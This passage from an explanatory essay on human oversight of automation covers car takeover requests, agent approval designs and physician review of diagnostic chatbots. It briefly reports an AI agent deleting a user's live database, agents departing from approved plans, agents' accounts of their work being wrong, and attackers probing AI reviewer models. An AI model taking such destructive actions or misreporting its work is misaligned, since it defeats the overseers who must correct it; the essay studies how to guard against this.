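| "Take over within T seconds, or refuse." | The system switches off after T seconds (if the driver refuses, it keeps control) | 2 |
| "Take over within T seconds." | The system switches off after T seconds | 3 |
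| "Take over now. The system is switching off." | The system switches off almost at once | 4 |

Waiting for the driver and switching off on a timer give the same result whenever the driver takes over. The advantage of waiting therefore comes only from unanswered requests:

Advantage = P(no response) × (benefit of an automatic stop + cost of a car that nobody controls)

This is positive as long as an automatic stop is better than a car without a driver, so the ranking is unsurprising. The more useful result is that the best design fits neither Level 3, which leaves fallback to the driver, nor Level 4, which does not expect the driver to respond at all. The 2014 version of J3016 had a level for it, called High Automation. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either restoring that level or widening Level 3 to include the design. UN rules now require something close to this design through the minimum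 risk manoeuvre.

The ranking assumes that drivers respond equally often whether or not the car can stop by itself. But a driver who knows the car can stop may finish an email before responding. This delay makes the outcome worse only if the driver would have handled the situation better than the automatic stop.

The option to refuse could help other overseers too. Without it, a driver who feels unable to take over can only do nothing. If an approval prompt offers only "yes" and "no", a user who cannot judge a command has to guess. A third option could send the command to somebody who can judge it.

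A controlled stop protects against an absent driver, but it puts a stationary car in front of other people. Suppose a driver behind is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, takes 2.5 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. This driver needs 165 metres to stop. If a bend or a hill hides the car until it is closer than that, the driver must swerve or hit it. Stopping on the hard shoulder avoids most of this risk, but some roads have no hard shoulder and some cars cannot change lanes by themselves.

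How often cars stop also matters. If a fleet makes 100,000 takeover requests a day and drivers ignore 2% of them, cars will stop on motorways 2,000 times a day. A test of the fallback should therefore count rear-end collisions and injuries to people who get out of the car, as well as the crashes the fallback prevents.

### More time for the driver

A car can give its driver more time by slowing down as soon as it makes the request. In an earlier example, the signal sounded 210 metres from a barrier, which left four seconds, and about 17% of drivers responded too late. If the car starts braking gently when the signal sounds, at 2 metres per second squared, the driver has ten seconds before the car must brake hard, and only about 0.3% respond too late.

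Early braking probably makes drivers more likely to take over. Inagaki and Sheridan add that when the car can also stop by itself, this helps only if drivers handle the emergency better than the automation would.

The car can also make its request earlier for drivers who need longer. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's gaze, and sensors in the wheel and pedals. Heart rate and similar signals are less dependable because movement disturbs the measurements. The buffer also has to be long enough to cover any error in the prediction. Liang and colleagues suggest a longer buffer for drivers who need longer to take over, since a slow takeover often means the situation is difficult. One experiment in their review also found seven seconds too long at 80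 kilometres an hour but suitable between 100 and 130.

The review's average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and average buffer of 6.00 seconds add up to 8.65 seconds. Given the spread of takeover times in the meta-analysis, the slowest 1% of drivers would need more than 7.3 seconds to begin taking over, which leaves them little more than a second. A car that identified these drivers in advance could restore their buffer by alerting them almost five seconds earlier, but only if it had already detected the hazard. That is realistic for a motorway exit, but not for an accident that has just happened.

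Warnings can also come too early. They can then look like false alarms, and they may encourage complacency. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve as the time budget grows and then gradually get worse. They give no numbers for this hypothesis, and their "outcome" combines safety with the driver's comfort and opinion. In the experiments they cite, safety mostly levelled off with very long budgets rather than falling. There is much stronger evidence that too little time is dangerous.

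### Agent actions that can wait

Few of an agent's actions have to take effect immediately, so designers can often give its overseer hours instead of seconds to review them. The argument for delays and reversible actions is based on how they work, because none of the approval experiments described earlier tested them.

Delaying the execution of an agent's decision helps only if something reveals the mistake during the delay. If Grigorev's command had scheduled the deletion for the following week while his course platform ran as usual, he would have had no reason to look. If it had taken the platform offline at once but kept the data for a week, the outage would have alerted him while he could still reverse the command. The visible effect should therefore come well before the irreversible one. The company has to pay for the extra storage, and it may have to erase some data before the delay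 ends, for example when a customer asks it to.

Staged release limits how many people a mistake can reach. Suppose an agent prepares invoices for 10,000 customers, sends 100 of them, and waits a day for complaints. Even if every invoice is wrong, the mistake reaches only 1% of customers. But if one in 200 is wrong, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 are all correct. A first stage of 600 would include at least one wrong invoice about 95% of the time, although a customer would still have to notice it and complain.

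If users can undo an action, they can let the agent proceed and check its work later, which also reduces the number of approvals. Designers need to be strict about which actions count as reversible. A refund returns a customer's money, but nobody can take back a password once a stranger has copied it. Actions that can't be undone still need a decision beforehand.

When an overseer approves a plan before work starts, one decision replaces many small ones, and rejecting the plan wastes little effort. But an agent may depart from the plan or carry out a sound plan badly, as happened in the Magentic-UI studies, so the plan has to be exact enough for software to enforce. "Remove the duplicate resources" would have been too vague, because it does not identify which ones Grigorev meant. If the plan had listed the duplicates by name, even a simple program could have stopped the command before it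 reached the live database.

### Fewer requests, with better information

Risk-based approval sends people only the actions that could do serious harm, which should leave them more attention for each one. In Turan's simulation, it let fewer dangerous actions through. The evidence from real people is weaker, since participants in Yan's experiment were no stricter when a model sent them only the riskier actions.

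Automated first review has more support. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 11% of dangerous commands, whereas paid testers approved about 86%. Only that 11% gets through if the system blocks every command the check flags, but the share rises to 88% if it passes flagged commands to people who approve as readily as the testers did. A warning would probably make people more careful than the testers were, but a company should measure how much before it lets one person overrule a block.

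A company that automates review also has to show that the reviewer model catches what people missed. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. In some ways, a model is easier to test than a person, since it does not get tired and a company can run thousands of planted cases overnight, but an attacker can also run thousands of attempts. If the reviewer and the agent use the same underlying model, they may also share blind spots, and the reviewer will then tend to miss the errors the agent makes.

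Better information can help people who still have to approve actions, as it did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Some of this information, such as the cloud provider's list of live databases, should come from outside the agent, because an agent's account of its work can be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw logs and grouping related actions into a single review. They also want an approver who does not benefit from approval. Grigorev could not meet that condition because he was waiting for the agent to finish his own project. Mitchell and colleagues propose these ideas in a position paper and do not test them. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

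A hospital can also look at which corrections take up its reviewers' time. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians change AI-drafted messages. Messages that interpreted clinical information individually took the longest to edit, but scheduling edits were frequent enough to take the most time in total. Giving the software access to the appointment calendar might therefore free more time for clinical checking than improving its medical knowledge would.

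### Physicians who review AI consultations later

Google researchers have tested a way to reduce the time each medical case requires. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call it asynchronous oversight because the physician reviews the consultation after it ends. A chatbot named g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or individual advice. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a note proposing a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician edits these and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

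In a test of this approach with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who holds three 20-minute consultations an hour could review five cases instead.

The reviewing physicians were less successful as a check. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13 (counts calculated from the published percentages). They also judged that the reviewing physicians had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases. Part of this may be disagreement about style, and the reviewing physicians had no training for the task, which they found demanding. They did consistently correct details that the AI had invented. The study is good evidence that later review saves time, but not that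 it makes the diagnosis more accurate.

This design works poorly for urgent cases. If an interview suggests a heart attack, a physician who reads the note the next morning is too late. The chatbot could tell patients with certain symptoms to call an ambulance immediately, but only if it asks about those symptoms. It covered 64% of the warning signs listed for the scenarios, more than the clinicians in the comparison groups did. The reviewing physicians also wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case and contact the patient.

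Live review is faster but needs more staff. Vedadi and colleagues describe a chatbot from the company Alan. A general practitioner must rate every reply it gives within 15 minutes, and even that service excludes high-risk conversations.

Google's first clinic study also used live supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a related chatbot interviewed 100 patients in Boston up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints, for which nobody had validated the system. A physician watched each conversation through screen-sharing and could interrupt for any of four reasons, including potential harm to the patient.

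The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but with 100 patients, the true share of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The study included no planted dangerous replies, so it also does not show how reliably the supervisors would have recognised one. Live supervision takes up a physician for the whole conversation, which is the time that later review is meant to save.

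Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care with the health provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

### Taking the function away

If a test shows that overseers cannot do their part, and no other remedy is good enough, it may be right to withdraw the function, at least in the conditions where they failed. BMW and Mercedes gave commercial and regulatory reasons for dropping Level 3, but a failed test would be an equally good reason.

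Suppose a car reliably detects stationary objects 60 metres away. At 108 kilometres an hour, it needs 90 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the driver has to notice the object first. At 80 kilometres an hour, it needs 49 metres, so it can stop without help if it starts braking within about half a second. If drivers fail their test at the higher speed, limiting the system to 80 removes the task they could not do. The customer gets a less useful product, and narrower limits can also create more handovers, as when a system that works only on dry roads has to return control whenever it starts to rain.

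For agents, the equivalent is to remove permissions. Bengio and colleagues list least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. If Grigorev's agent had lacked permission to delete databases, his course data would have survived whatever he approved. He would have had to delete any live databases himself, but that is needed so rarely that the burden would be small.

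Utah has instead kept the function and removed the person. State officials waived legal requirements so that an AI program could handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The program, Doctronic, renews them without a doctor. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. By October, three more companies and two large health systems had joined the experiment, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). Removing the doctor avoids relying on a check that might not work, but the program then has to be safe enough by itself. Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosing a new patient, which should at least make the program's safety easier to test.

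### Compared with a person alone

Withdrawing a function can also make people less safe. A machine with an imperfect overseer may still be safer than a person working alone, because it prevents mistakes that the person would have made. For a driver and a car facing the same hazards, the combination is safer if

machine's miss rate × overseer's miss rate + new crashes per hazard < unaided driver's miss rate

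Suppose unaided drivers fail to avoid one hazard in 1,000, and overseers fail to avoid 28% of the hazards that the machine misses, as in the Volvo experiment. If automation causes no new crashes, the combination is safer than an unaided driver if the machine misses fewer than one hazard in 280. If automation also causes one crash for every 2,000 hazards, for example by stopping in traffic, the machine must miss fewer than one in 560.

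To settle the question, researchers would have to compare people working alone, the machine with its fallback, and the two together on the same kinds of cases, preferably assigned at random. Comparing crashes per kilometre is not enough if drivers use the system mainly on motorways, which are safer than other roads. In medicine, the people working alone should have kept up their skills. Otherwise, the software could look better simply because doctors who depend on it have got worse at working without it.

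Google's studies do not provide this comparison. The clinicians that Vedadi and colleagues compared with g-AMIE worked under its unfamiliar restrictions and could not give advice as they normally would. In Boston, evaluators rated the chatbot's diagnoses and the physicians' as similar in overall quality. But the physicians were not working unaided, because the clinic had sent them the chatbot's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment.

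The roles can also be reversed so that the AI checks the person. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes medical workers at a clinic in Nairobi who used AI to check their work. They keep practising the skills they need when the software fails. If the tool misses an error, the patient receives the same care as without it, unless the tool has made the clinician less careful. A clinic can also measure the benefit fairly easily by switching the tool on for a random half of its consultations.

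A system that does better than an unaided person may be worth using even if its overseer often fails. Its makers should still add any fallback that would prevent more harm. Even if Uber's Volvo test cars had been safer than ordinary drivers, Uber would not have been justified in switching off the cars' emergency braking.
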